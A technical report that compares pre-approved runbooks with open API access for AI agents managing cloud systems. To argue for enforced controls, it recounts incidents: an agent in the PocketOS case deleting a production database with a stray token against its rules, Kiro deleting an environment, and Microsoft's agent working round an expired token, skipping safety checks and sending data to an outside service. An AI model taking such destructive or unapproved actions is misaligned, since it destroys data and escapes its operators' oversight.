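# Pre-approved runbooks for cloud operations started by AI

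## What a runbook is and how an AI agent comes to run one

A runbook is a predefined procedure for a routine task in running computer systems, such as installing a patch, restarting a server or deleting unused storage. Many runbooks are pages of instructions that staff follow by hand, while others are files that a machine executes. *Implement change*, a page of advice from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses the word for both.

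AI agents now do some of this work. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, here ones that read or change cloud systems. An organisation can give an agent credentials for everything the cloud provider offers, or restrict it to a catalogue, a complete list of runbooks that people have reviewed in advance and that take only a few checked values from the agent.

### How a request changes a cloud system

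A company that rents computing from a cloud provider creates, changes and deletes its servers, disks and user accounts by sending requests to the provider's API (application programming interface), the set of operations that the provider's software accepts over the network. Clicks in the web console and typed commands both result in such requests. On AWS, a company can delete a virtual disk, called a volume, with a single request containing the operation name, DeleteVolume, and the volume's identifier. AWS carries out the request without an employee looking at it first.

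According to AWS's *How IAM works*, an introduction to the provider's permission service (Identity and Access Management, or IAM), a request contains the action, the resource it concerns, the principal (the person or program asking) and circumstances such as the time and the network address. IAM authenticates the principal and collects the policies that apply. It denies the request unless a policy explicitly allows the action, and an explicit denial in any policy overrides every permission. Programs often act under a role, an identity with its own permissions that they take on temporarily. Permissions can be narrow; permission to delete roles, for example, does not let a principal delete a group.

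IAM checks who is requesting which action on which resource. Policies can include conditions, such as the date or a label on the resource, but IAM does not evaluate the reason for the request. It treats a request to delete the payroll database's disk the same as a request to delete a leftover test disk, unless somebody has written a condition that distinguishes them.

A language model produces only text, so something has to turn its text into a request. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software, sets out the usual steps. A program known as a server offers tools, each with a name, a description and an input schema, which is a formal statement of the parameters the tool takes. The application around the model fetches the list and shows it to the model. The model picks a tool and writes out its name and arguments, the application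 sends them to the server, and the server does the work and returns a result for the model to read. A call to delete one volume might look like this:

```json
{ "name": "delete_unused_volume",
  "arguments": { "volume_id": "vol-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890" } }
```

Nothing in the cloud has changed yet. The server still has to check the arguments and send its own API request, under whatever cloud identity it uses. The server's code and that identity's permissions therefore determine what changes the model can cause. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate all inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. It also lets a server list different tools depending on the caller's authorisation, so one agent can see four runbooks and another none.

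Tools differ greatly in what they let an agent do. When AWS made its MCP server generally available in May 2026, it advertised that agents could call any AWS API through a single tool (AWS, 2026). With this free-form API access, an agent can compose any call its permissions allow. Another server might offer only one tool for each runbook. Messages to both servers have the same form, a tool name and some arguments.

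### Procedures that a service executes and texts that an agent reads

AWS Systems Manager Automation is a service that executes runbooks. AWS describes a runbook as a YAML or JSON file (two text formats for structured data) that declares parameters and lists steps. Each step uses one of 20 action types, which determines its inputs, behaviour and outputs. The service, rather than the person or program that started the runbook, performs the steps in order. Amazon supplies runbooks for common jobs such as restarting servers, and customers can write their own, including steps that run Python or PowerShell scripts.

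A minimal runbook for deleting a disk volume might take one parameter, the volume's identifier. Its steps would confirm that the volume isn't attached to any machine, take a snapshot (a backup copy) and then delete the volume. The runbook's author can restrict the parameter with `allowedPattern`, which accepts only values of a certain form, or `allowedValues`, which accepts only values from a fixed list. IAM policies control who can start which runbook. Whoever starts this one chooses the volume, but cannot skip the snapshot, change the order of the steps or add a step.

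Amazon has also used "runbook" in a different sense, for written notes for an AI agent. AWS DevOps Agent, which AWS (2026) released for general use in March 2026, investigates faults in cloud applications. AWS's *DevOps Agent Runbooks* describes an early feature that let customers type these notes into a settings page. Each note had a title and a description, which the agent used to choose a note to consult. One sample note advised the agent to search the company's wiki for background. Amazon later converted all of these runbooks into "skills", which are folders of written instructions that the agent loads when they seem relevant to its task. AWS's *DevOps Agent Skills* warns that the agent may skip a skill with a vague description, even if its instructions are well written.

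Agent SOPs (standard operating procedures), which Amazon offered through its MCP server, are easier to mistake for executable runbooks. AWS's *Agent SOPs* calls them tested workflows and "automated procedures". In its main example, a user asks for a production-ready private network, and the AI assistant creates the subnets, route tables, gateways and security groups itself, following the SOP's guidance. In January 2026, when it announced a set of SOPs for deploying web applications, AWS (2026) defined them more exactly as "structured, natural language instructions". Skills replaced Agent SOPs in May 2026, in the same release that gave agents the single tool for every API.

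All of these texts are better called guidance documents, because an agent reads their instructions and may follow them, but nothing enforces them. The word "runbook" can then refer only to the stored procedure that a service executes.

Only the executable runbook limits what can happen. Guidance affects what an agent is likely to do, but the permissions the agent needs to follow the guidance also allow it to do otherwise. Suppose an agent reads in a guidance document that it should take a snapshot of a volume before deleting it. The agent needs permission to delete the volume, so IAM will allow the deletion even if there is no snapshot, and no component checks the agent's requests against the document. The agent might skip the snapshot because it lost track of the instruction during a long task, or it might carry on after the snapshot failed.

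With an executable runbook, the permission to delete can belong to the runbook's execution role, while the agent has permission only to start the runbook. The agent then cannot delete a volume without the snapshot, though it can still name one or many wrong volumes.

This holds only if the agent has no other route to the same operation. If its credentials also permit a direct DeleteVolume request, the runbook is only advisory. The runbook's parameters must also be narrow. Automation steps can run scripts, so somebody could write a runbook that accepts a command as its parameter and executes it, and approving that runbook would amount to approving almost anything.

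Replacing prose with code does not by itself make a skill a runbook either. AWS's *Document history* records that since July 2026 the DevOps Agent (which Amazon now calls AWS Ops Agent) has had an optional sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run code that comes with a skill. It can also write and run its own code there. A script in a skill may well make the agent more reliable, but the agent still chooses whether to use it.

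Guidance documents are still useful for work such as finding out why a database is slow, because that takes judgement and the steps can't all be fixed in advance. The difference between guidance and a fixed sequence of steps matters once the agent can make changes, and since August 2026 operators have been able to direct Amazon's agent to make them.

### Where pre-approval comes from

Once the steps of an operation are fixed, someone can approve it in advance, as IT departments did long before AI agents existed. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, defines a change broadly. AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4* quotes the definition as the addition, modification or removal of anything that could directly or indirectly affect a service, so deleting a disk can easily qualify. Normally, one person must request a change, another must assess the risk, and a manager or board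 must authorise it.

The official glossary of ITIL (2011) defines a standard change as a pre-authorised change that is "low risk, relatively common and follows a procedure or work instruction". Its examples are a password reset and the issue of standard equipment to a new employee. Unlike other changes, a standard change does not require a formal request for change, but staff still log each instance in a simpler way, such as through a service request.

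ServiceNow's *Change types* (2026), part of the manual for a product that many companies use to manage such requests, repeats the definition almost word for word. ServiceNow adds that a standard change has a proven history of success, and doesn't require approval by colleagues or the change advisory board. People therefore approve the procedure. A runbook approved this way has a standing approval, which is given once to the runbook and its permitted range of parameters and covers every later run within that range. The alternative is per-run approval, where a person reviews one execution with its particular parameters and decides whether to approve it.

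Amazon built the idea into a tool called Change Manager. As AWS explains, an administrator writes a change template that lists the Automation runbooks a requester may choose from, names the approvers and states whether requests may run without an approval step. The organisation can require a review of the template before anyone uses it. Auto-approval does not apply during a change freeze, a period such as a big sale when the business wants no changes made. Amazon closed Change Manager to new customers on 7 November 2025, so a team starting today has to build the same arrangement with other tools.

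AWS's *Change enablement in the cloud* argues for pre-approving more changes. It says that automated tests and automated rollback turn large, risky changes into small, frequent ones, and that organisations can then treat as standard many changes that used to need individual approval. This argument is persuasive for software releases, where the old version can be kept available, but much weaker for clean-up work. AWS concedes that not every change can be reversed, and deleting a disk that has no backup is a clear example.

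Clean-up also differs from the glossary's examples in how the target is identified. An employee who asks for a password reset knows which account is theirs. The difficult part of deleting unused disks is picking them, and approving the deletion procedure does not settle who does that.

A standard change is also only a rule, and an administrator with enough access can ignore it. Google closed off the other routes to production (the live systems that serve users). *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company sends risky production commands through intermediary programs called safe proxies. These are part of a project named Zero Touch Prod, which requires every production change to be made by automation, checked beforehand by software or made through an audited emergency override. Google estimates that the project could have prevented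 or mitigated about 13% of all the outages it evaluated. This in-house estimate predates AI agents, so it is at most a hint of how much such controls would help with them.

The concern that led to the proxies applies here too, however. Some of Google's command-line tools can switch off servers, and a command with the wrong scope can stop several services at once. Engineers therefore send such commands to a program called the Tool Proxy, which logs the request and checks that the engineer belongs to a permitted group. If the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for a second person to approve it. It then runs the command and returns the output. Except in emergencies, the servers refuse administrative connections from anywhere else.

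A proxy of this kind does not have to prescribe the steps of an operation. In Google's published sample policy, an administrator may run the tool for Borg, the company's cluster management system, with any parameters if someone from a group of leads approves. The policy ensures that every use of the tool goes through the proxy, is recorded and is approved by a second person. A catalogue of pre-approved runbooks combines this single route with the fixed procedure and advance approval of a standard change.

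It also has the drawbacks of a proxy. Google lists the cost of maintenance, the risk that everything stops if the proxy fails, errors in the access policy, the proxy's appeal to attackers, and reluctance among engineers who would rather connect directly.

### A request to remove the unused disks

Suppose an engineer types "remove the unused disks" to an agent whose catalogue contains a runbook for deleting one volume. The agent must first work out which disks the engineer means. The request could cover one team's disks or the whole company's, and it could include disks detached this morning or only those that have been idle for months.

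The next step is to decide whether the disks are unused. The cloud provider can report that a disk isn't attached to any machine, but not whether anyone still needs its data. A detached disk may hold the only copy of last year's accounts. The agent could decide from what it finds, the runbook could include a rule for deciding, or the disk's owner could decide.

The engineer may not have permission to delete those volumes, even though the runbook's execution role does. If the agent starts the runbook for anyone who asks, the engineer can use it to delete them without that permission.

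Someone also has to be able to tell what happened when a colleague looks for a missing disk a month later. The provider's log can show that the disk was deleted and which role deleted it. If every run uses that same role, the log entry will not show who requested the deletion or why anyone believed the disk was unused, and the disk is no longer there to examine.

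## Free-form API access compared with a fixed set of actions

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to delete one leftover volume in staging, the copy of a system where a team tests changes before release. With free-form API access, the agent finds the volume's identifier and sends a DeleteVolume request. With a catalogue of runbooks, it passes the same identifier to the deletion runbook. If all goes well, both methods delete the volume, and the only difference in the result is that the runbook also leaves a snapshot.

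The routes differ in what else the agent could have done. In the table below, the agent with free-form access has credentials that cover all the company's disks and servers. The other agent can start only one runbook, which accepts only staging volumes detached for at least 30 days.

| What could go wrong | Free-form API access | Deletion runbook |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks the wrong staging volume | The volume is lost | The volume is lost if it passes the checks, but a snapshot remains |
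| The agent picks a production volume | The volume is lost, once the agent has detached it | The runbook refuses |
| The snapshot fails | The agent can delete the volume anyway | The runbook stops |
| The agent tidies up old snapshots too | The backups are lost | No runbook does this |
| The agent repeats the deletion in a loop | Every volume is at risk | Every volume that passes the checks is at risk |
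| The agent decides to shut down a server instead | The server stops | No runbook does this |

### Counting what an agent can reach

Let $P$ be the set of requests that the agent's credentials permit, where each request is an operation on a resource with particular arguments. With free-form access, a single request can produce any effect in

$E_{\text{free}} = \{\text{effect}(p) : p \in P\}$

For a catalogue $C$, let $V_b$ be the set of valid parameter values for runbook $b$. A single run can then produce any effect in

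$E_{\text{cat}} = \bigcup_{b \in C} \{\text{effect}(b, v) : v \in V_b\}$

A series of requests or runs may let the agent do more than the individual steps suggest. For example, if $P$ includes a request that grants new permissions, the agent can use it to enlarge $P$. Runbooks also don't always allow the agent to do less than direct API requests would. A runbook acts under its own execution role, so it may be able to delete resources that the agent's credentials don't let it touch.

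In a hypothetical example, a company has 200 volumes, 40 of them in staging. Of those 40, 15 are detached, including 6 that have been detached for at least 30 days. If the agent's credentials permit 12 operations that change a volume, it can choose from 12 × 200 = 2,400 combinations of operation and volume, before varying arguments such as a disk's new size. The deletion runbook limits it to 6 options, because it can only delete staging volumes that have been detached for at least 30 days.

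An administrator could get most of that reduction without a runbook by writing an IAM policy that permits only DeleteVolume on volumes with a staging label. That leaves 40 combinations, 25 of which would fail because AWS doesn't delete volumes that are attached to a server. The runbook brings the remaining 15 down to 6 by checking how long each volume has been detached, which the IAM policy can't do. The runbook also guarantees the snapshot.

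Now suppose the catalogue gains a second runbook, which corrects a volume's environment label. If 10 production volumes have also been detached for 30 days, the agent can relabel them as staging and then delete them, which raises the number of volumes it can delete from 6 to 16. Reviewers therefore have to consider runbooks in combination, even when a new one looks harmless on its own.

These counts don't measure harm, since adding a label and deleting the payroll database each count as one. The blast radius, the most that one wrong execution could damage, is a more useful measure of harm. Here it is one volume with a snapshot.

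### Free-form access as AWS and Microsoft offer it

AWS's MCP server comes close to pure free-form access. Its `call_aws` tool can execute any of more than 15,000 API operations with the user's existing credentials, according to AWS, or most of them, according to the user guide, *Understanding the MCP Server tools*. A second tool, `run_script`, runs Python code the agent has written. The script has the user's cloud permissions but no network access, and it can't read the user's local files. One script can make many API calls, so a loop that deletes 40 volumes may appear as a single tool call to a person approving calls one at a time. If the user has set up several credential profiles, the agent can choose one for each request, so it can do anything that any of them permits.

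IAM policies limit what an agent can do through a managed AWS MCP server. AWS's *Understanding IAM for Managed AWS MCP Servers* explains that the server marks every request it forwards, and a policy can deny marked requests. A company can therefore let an engineer delete storage by hand while denying the same deletion to the engineer's agent. However, an agent that also has a command line and the same credentials can send the request directly, without the mark, and it will be allowed if the engineer's own request would be. AWS also warns that an earlier kind of rule for blocking the server no longer has any effect, so companies that used one need to check their policies.

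Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, named for site reliability engineering (the work of keeping services running), has more limits than Microsoft advertises. On its page about the agent, Microsoft says that it can run any command in `az`, the command-line tool for the Azure cloud, and that only the permissions of the agent's identity constrain it. By default the identity can only read, and the customer grants anything more. But Microsoft also states on the same page that the agent never runs delete or remove commands and blocks all commands for Key Vault, where customers keep passwords and keys. If an engineer asked it to delete a staging volume, it would return an error and direct the engineer to the web portal.

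Microsoft's agent has free-form access with a list of prohibitions, so anything the list omits remains possible. The commands Microsoft gives as examples include resizing a virtual machine and assigning a role, which gives someone permissions. Depending on its run mode, the agent may need a person's approval before running them. A catalogue allows only the operations it lists, so one that nobody has thought about is unavailable.

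### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, it came across a credential that didn't match. Without asking anyone, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It looked for a way to do so and found an API token, a string that works as a password for programs, in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it also authorised every other operation in Railway's API. The agent sent one `volumeDelete` request.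 Railway carried it out immediately, with no confirmation step, and the production data was deleted in nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

Cursor's instructions and the project's own rules both prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, but Crane's main conclusion, that written rules did not prevent the deletion, doesn't depend on that explanation.

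Press accounts differ on what the agent was supposed to be doing. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says PocketOS used the agent on live infrastructure rather than in a test environment. Crane says the task was in staging, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway agrees in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that nobody told the agent to delete a database. The agent reached production because the token gave it access, not because its task required it.

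Accounts also differ on whether the data was recovered. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data. That matches Crane's first post, written while he was rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. But on 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data; Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) reproduces his message. Abdelwahab confirms that the customer has all of it back. Railway keeps separate offsite backups for disasters, and the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface.

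Crane also complains that every Railway token has full authority. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but admits that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have prevented the loss. Crane is partly right, though, because none of these limits would have confined the token to domain operations. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes him conceding that keeping a production key on the computer was his company's mistake.

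A catalogue would have prevented some of these steps. If the agent's only way to delete a volume had been a runbook for detached staging volumes, the attempt would have failed, because this volume held a live production database. A runbook that copied the volume elsewhere before deleting it would have limited the damage from any mistake the checks missed.

But a catalogue doesn't prevent an agent from using a stray credential. An agent that can read the file containing it and reach Railway's API over the network can send the same request, whatever tools are on its official list. Railway already offered such a list through its MCP server, and Abdelwahab claims that these predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The PocketOS agent bypassed them and called the API directly, so the claim can hold only for an agent that has no other access to the API.

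Railway's own fix applies however a deletion is requested. Deletions through its API now take effect after 48 hours, and the customer can undo them until then. The web dashboard already had this delay when the agent sent its request.

### The Kiro outage

Amazon had its own incident in December 2025, although the company disputes the cause. Rosner-Uddin (2026), in the Financial Times report *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, described a 13-hour interruption to one AWS system after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. Four people familiar with the matter said Kiro had concluded that it should "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that AI tools had the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers had not obtained a second person's approval, which was normally required. They also described an earlier outage involving another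 of Amazon's AI tools.

Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. The company says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

The dispute over whether to blame the AI matters little for the choice between open access and a catalogue. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved, and told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which Kiro could use. If any tool or person with that role could have caused the outage, that is a reason to restrict the role for all of them. A catalogue with no runbook for deleting a whole environment would have prevented Kiro from carrying out its plan, provided that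 Kiro could not use the engineer's role directly. Amazon instead made peer review mandatory for production access.

### Changes that nobody foresaw

The main objection to a catalogue is that it contains only operations anticipated in advance. Microsoft's team ran into this problem when it built Azure SRE Agent, as Sanchit Mehta (2025) recounts in *Context Engineering Lessons from Building Azure SRE Agent*. The team began with a separate tool for every action, each with its own safeguards, and had more than 100 tools within two weeks. Every unforeseen case needed another tool. When the agent misused a tool, the team added a safeguard, and when a safeguard proved too strict, it added an exception. The agent could handle situations the team had planned for but was brittle in others.

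The team then gave the agent two broad tools, `az` and `kubectl`, the command line for Kubernetes, which runs applications across many servers. The models' training had already covered both. The team later merged more than 50 specialised agents into a few general ones, and Mehta reports that reliability improved. When one of the team's own deployments was failing, the agent found a quota error in the logs, looked up the subscription's limits and filed a support ticket for a higher quota, although nobody had built a tool for any of these steps.

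Mehta gives no before-and-after figures for the switch to wide tools. In the example, the agent mostly investigated, and the only thing it created was a support ticket. The experience is good evidence against a fixed list of ways to examine a system, but much weaker evidence against a fixed list of changes, especially as the finished product still won't delete anything.

One reply to the objection is therefore to let the agent read widely but make changes only through runbooks. On AWS, an administrator could make the MCP server read-only for agents, except for the request that starts a runbook. Reading carries risks too. The PocketOS agent found its token by reading a file. Microsoft's agent once found a password or key in a customer's code, repeated it in its investigation report, and stored it in its memory with a reminder not to use it. Another time, it had no tool for reading a screenshot,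 so it uploaded the image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. Wide read access should exclude places where secrets are kept, and there should be limits on where the agent can send what it reads.

When no runbook covers a change, an agent can propose it as code for review. Many companies describe their cloud resources in text files, and an automated pipeline changes the cloud to match the files. The agent can edit a file and open a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it takes effect.

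AWS's *Automated Incident Remediation with AWS DevOps Agent and Kiro CLI* works through an example. The DevOps Agent investigates an alarm and writes a plan for fixing the fault, but does not carry it out. Kiro, running unattended, edits the files on a separate branch. Its written instructions allow it to change at most three files and forbid new files and deletions. If the plan is ambiguous, it should change nothing. A build job then checks the number of files, looks for edits to protected ones and tests the syntax. A developer approves or rejects the pull request, and the pipeline deploys approved changes.

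Kiro's instructions ban deletions, but the build job doesn't check for them, so the reviewer has to enforce the ban. Even short edits need careful review, because removing a few lines from a file can cause the pipeline to delete the database those lines describe.

Making changes through pull requests is slower than using a runbook with standing approval, because a person has to review every change. It also works only for resources that the files describe. Leftover disks were often created by hand or are no longer mentioned in any file, so a pull request can't easily remove them, and a runbook or a person has to do it instead.

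### Restricting the environment instead of the agent

Microsoft's team has since argued for a different emphasis in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (August 2026), which recommends putting controls beyond the agent's reach and letting it work freely within them. The team assumes that an agent will eventually do the wrong thing, either because it has read a hostile instruction or through its own error. Instructions can't rule this out, and neither can controls that run where the agent can alter them. A person could approve every change, but would then still be operating the system one click at a time.

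In an early test, the agent's GitHub token had expired. The agent read the source code of the program running it, reconstructed the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens for later use. The team now runs the agent's code in a small isolated virtual machine that can connect only to destinations the team has allowed. No real credential enters the machine. Programs there receive a placeholder, which a proxy outside the machine replaces with the real credential. Each placeholder works once, for one operation at one destination during one tool call.

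These measures address the part of the PocketOS deletion that a catalogue does not cover. Blocking network access would have stopped the agent's request to Railway, unless the agent needed Railway's API for its ordinary work. Microsoft points out that this is a common problem, because agents often have to reach the same services where a stolen credential is useful.

Isolation doesn't make an authorised action correct, as another of the team's incidents shows. The agent was instructed to run five safety checks before deallocating a virtual machine, which takes it out of service. The logging service failed after the agent had completed only three. The agent noticed that the case resembled an earlier one in which deallocation had been safe, and went ahead. A runbook could have made the five checks preconditions, tests that must pass immediately before a step changes anything, and it would have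 stopped when the fourth could not run.

Microsoft is building something more flexible, a guard outside the agent that scores each proposed action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence for it is. Low-risk actions would proceed, and the rest would wait for a person. Its advantage is that it could handle actions that have no runbook. But it would have to assess the evidence afresh each time, and the team prefers fixed rules to a model's judgement where possible. The guard is unfinished. For now, the agent can read freely in production, but every change needs a person's approval and deletions are blocked, which is stricter than the title of the team's post suggests.

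The opposition in the title is partly a difference in wording. If an agent's identity can only start runbooks, the catalogue is a restriction on the environment, enforced by the cloud provider's permission system. The team found gaps in its own controls that a catalogue could also have. In one case, the agent could still carry out a blocked action through a different channel. In another, an MCP server could widen what its tools did after the team had connected it, and the protocol offered no way to detect the change. A catalogue would have similar gaps if someone added a general-purpose tool alongside the runbooks or edited a runbook after its approval.

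## Choosing which operations to pre-approve

A team has to decide which operations go into the catalogue and which of those the agent may run without asking anyone. AWS's design guidance *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes* recommends preauthorising repeatable changes if they follow a consistent workflow that enforces the organisation's change policies. Almost any operation with fixed steps could meet that condition, including some that would be disastrous if the agent picked the wrong target. The team therefore needs a way to rank its operations before it approves any.

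### Listing, scoring and assigning

A few months of tickets and cloud logs are enough to draft a first list. Tickets show what people ask for, and the logs show what staff did, including work that had no ticket. One ticket titled "clean up disks" may account for 40 DeleteVolume requests in the logs. The team should count how often each operation recurs and split it wherever the risk differs, so that deleting a staging volume and deleting a production volume are separate entries. It should leave out any operation whose steps change every time.

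The team then scores each entry on reversibility, blast radius, speed of detecting an error, and frequency.

The number of hours needed to recover from an operation is more informative than a yes or no on whether it is reversible. Datadog, whose monitoring service can also clean up unused cloud resources, lists the undo step, if any, for each of its automated actions. It takes a final snapshot before deleting a Redshift cluster (a data warehouse), but saving an image of a server before deleting it is optional. For a NAT gateway, which lets machines in a private network reach the internet, Datadog lists no undo step and calls the deletion irreversible. But a NAT gateway stores no customer data, so the damage is an outage that lasts until the team builds another. Deleting a server without saving an image may destroy the only copy of its data.

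A runbook's blast radius depends on the parameters it accepts as much as on the operation it performs. A runbook that accepts one volume's identifier can damage only that volume, but one that accepts a label can damage every volume with that label.

The longer a mistake can go unnoticed, the longer the undo step must remain available. A web server that fails to restart sets off an alarm within minutes, but nobody may notice a deleted disk until the annual accounts are due. If the disk's snapshot expires after 30 days, someone who notices the loss after 90 days can't use it to restore the disk.

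Whether a runbook is worth writing depends on how often it will be used. If writing and testing one takes 40 hours and each run saves 15 minutes, the team recovers that time after 160 runs. That takes less than a month at 200 runs a month, but more than six years at two.

The table below applies these scores to an invented company.

| Operation | Time to recover | Most that one run can damage | Time to notice an error | Runs a month | Class |
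|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one of several web servers | Minutes | One server | Minutes | 60 | Standing approval |
| Delete a detached staging volume after a snapshot | 2 hours | One volume | Weeks | 200 | Standing approval |
| Delete the same volume with no snapshot | 400 hours, if possible at all | One volume and its data | Weeks | 200 | Exclusion until the runbook takes a snapshot |
| Delete an unused NAT gateway | An hour | One network's internet access | Minutes | 2 | Per-run approval |
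| Change the structure of a production database | Hours to days | The whole application | Minutes to weeks | 1 | Per-run approval |
| Switch off an audit log | Minutes, but the gap remains | The record of every other action | Possibly never | 1 | Exclusion |

Each column should be judged separately when assigning an operation to a class, rather than added to a total, because a good score in one can't make up for a disastrous score in another. An operation qualifies for standing approval if a wrong run does limited damage and staff have a tested way to undo it that will still work by the time they notice the mistake. Where the damage is greater or recovery is slower, a person should approve each run, if runs are rare enough to get proper attention. The agent can't start an excluded operation at all, so staff carry it out themselves.

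### Low-risk and high-risk sets

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run networks and IT systems, propose a similar division. They split $\mathcal{M}$, the set of mitigations (actions to relieve a fault) that an agent is permitted to take, into two:

$\mathcal{M} = \mathcal{M}^{\text{low}} \cup \mathcal{M}^{\text{high}}$

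Low-risk actions have well-tested rollback paths, while high-risk actions change the assumptions a system needs to work correctly or have side effects that may appear much later. The survey's examples of high-risk actions are schema migrations (changes to a database's structure), broad policy changes and permanent configuration edits. Each organisation decides where to draw the line, but must set it in enforced policy rather than in a prompt. The permission system then determines which runbooks in the catalogue need a person's approval, regardless of the agent's instructions.

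High-risk actions are still in $\mathcal{M}$, so the agent can take them once they pass the required checks and approvals. They correspond roughly to the operations that need per-run approval in this report. Excluded operations are outside $\mathcal{M}$.

The survey also proposes a numerical score for changes to network configuration:

$\text{Risk}(\Delta) = \alpha\,\text{Blast}(\Delta) + \beta\,\text{Novelty}(\Delta) + \gamma\,(1 - \text{Coverage}(\Delta))$

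Here $\Delta$ is the proposed change. Blast estimates its potential impact, Novelty measures how far it departs from changes known to be safe, and Coverage measures how much of the affected system the organisation's tests exercise. The organisation chooses the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ and a threshold. The agent may proceed only if the score is at or below the threshold and the change passes a policy check and a verification step.

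This scoring works better for configuration changes, which engineers can usually undo by restoring the old file, than for clean-up. Deleting one disk affects little else, and after 200 similar deletions it is neither novel nor untested. It would score low even if no copy of the disk existed, unless the organisation defined Blast to include permanent loss. The division into sets avoids this problem because it depends directly on whether an operation can be rolled back.

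A team should run its own trial restore before relying on that rollback, even if the feature is documented. Bilal and colleagues examined 13 operational systems built on language models. Five could propose or carry out changes, but none of the 13 demonstrated an independently assessed rollback mechanism. In December 2026, after the survey's search had ended, AWS updated its agent's documentation with instructions for rolling back a mitigation plan.

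### What the undo step is worth

In a hypothetical example, an agent runs a deletion runbook 200 times a month, and each run saves an engineer 15 minutes, for a total of 50 hours. The agent picks the wrong volume in 0.5% of runs, or once a month. If the runbook takes a snapshot first, undoing the mistake takes 2 hours, so the company still saves 48 hours that month. If no copy exists, staff spend 400 hours reconstructing the data, for a net loss of 350 hours.

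For $n$ runs that each save $s$ hours, with an error rate $p$ and a cost of $L$ hours per error, the monthly gain is

$G = n(s - pL)$

The company breaks even at an error rate of $p = s/L$, which is 12.5% with a snapshot and 0.0625%, or one wrong run in 1,600, without one. The agent in the example makes one mistake in 200 runs, which is 1/25 of the break-even rate with a snapshot and eight times the break-even rate without one.

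Adding snapshots to the runbook helps more than improving the agent. With snapshots, the company would gain 48 hours a month with the current agent and 50 with one that never made a mistake. Without snapshots, it would gain only 10 hours a month even if the agent's error rate fell tenfold, to 0.05%.

Accuracy is also hard to establish. If errors are independent, about two dozen correct runs in a row give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 12.5%, and the team can collect those within a week. Reaching the same confidence that the rate is below 0.0625% takes about 4,800 correct runs in a row, or two years of work, and the team could lose 400 hours to a single mistake during that time.

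Per-run approval doesn't make the version without a snapshot acceptable either. At five minutes each, 200 approvals take nearly 17 hours a month. If only one request in 200 is wrong, the approver would have to catch about 92% of the wrong runs for the company to break even, which is hard to do when the requests are nearly identical. With a snapshot, the approver would spend the same 17 hours a month to prevent at most 2 hours of repairs.

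The calculation leaves out some risks. If one restore in ten failed and staff had to reconstruct the data, the expected gain with snapshots would fall from 48 hours to 8. Errors may not be independent, since a faulty rule for recognising unused volumes would cause many wrong runs at once. An average is also a poor guide where one loss could close the company.

Two versions of an operation can fall into different classes depending on the undo step. AWS supplies a runbook for deleting an unused volume, AWSConfigRemediation-DeleteUnusedEBSVolume, which takes a snapshot if the optional parameter `CreateSnapshot` is set to true. An agent that controls this parameter can delete a volume without keeping a copy. A team could pre-approve a version that always takes the snapshot and keep the supplied version out of the catalogue.

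### Whether an agent should delete anything

Two of AWS's own products treat deletion in opposite ways. The company's operations agent, AWS Ops Agent, can make changes only if the customer turns that ability on, according to AWS's *What's new*. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, lists three kinds of operation that the agent refuses even if its role permits them and an operator approves:

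- **Deleting resources**, such as servers, storage buckets and database tables. AWS's reason is that operators should do this themselves, with their own credentials.
- **Changing permissions boundaries**, which cap the permissions an identity can have. These boundaries constrain the agent, so AWS doesn't let the agent modify them.
- **Passing a role to a service**, for example by launching a server that runs under that role. The agent could use the service to widen indirectly what it can do.

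AWS's Compute Optimizer, a service that finds savings, recommends taking a snapshot of any volume that has been unattached for 32 days or more and then deleting the volume (AWS, *Recommended actions*). Since November 2025, customers have been able to have the service do this automatically, using rules that run daily, weekly or monthly and select volumes by region and label (AWS, 2025). AWS argues that the rules save engineers' time.

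The two policies can be reconciled. Compute Optimizer applies a fixed rule and takes a snapshot first, while the operations agent composes each change to suit the situation. AWS's stated reason for the agent's refusal is about who authorizes a deletion. A customer who writes an automation rule gives that authorization in advance, as does one who grants a standing approval for a runbook.

Refusing all deletions is a simple policy that auditors can understand at once, and it prevents the agent from mistakenly requesting a deletion itself. However, unused disks continue to cost money until someone removes them, and an engineer who deletes them by hand may skip the snapshot. Takayama also notes that the agent explains, where possible, how to do the refused operation manually. An engineer who copies a wrong identifier from that advice will still delete the wrong disk.

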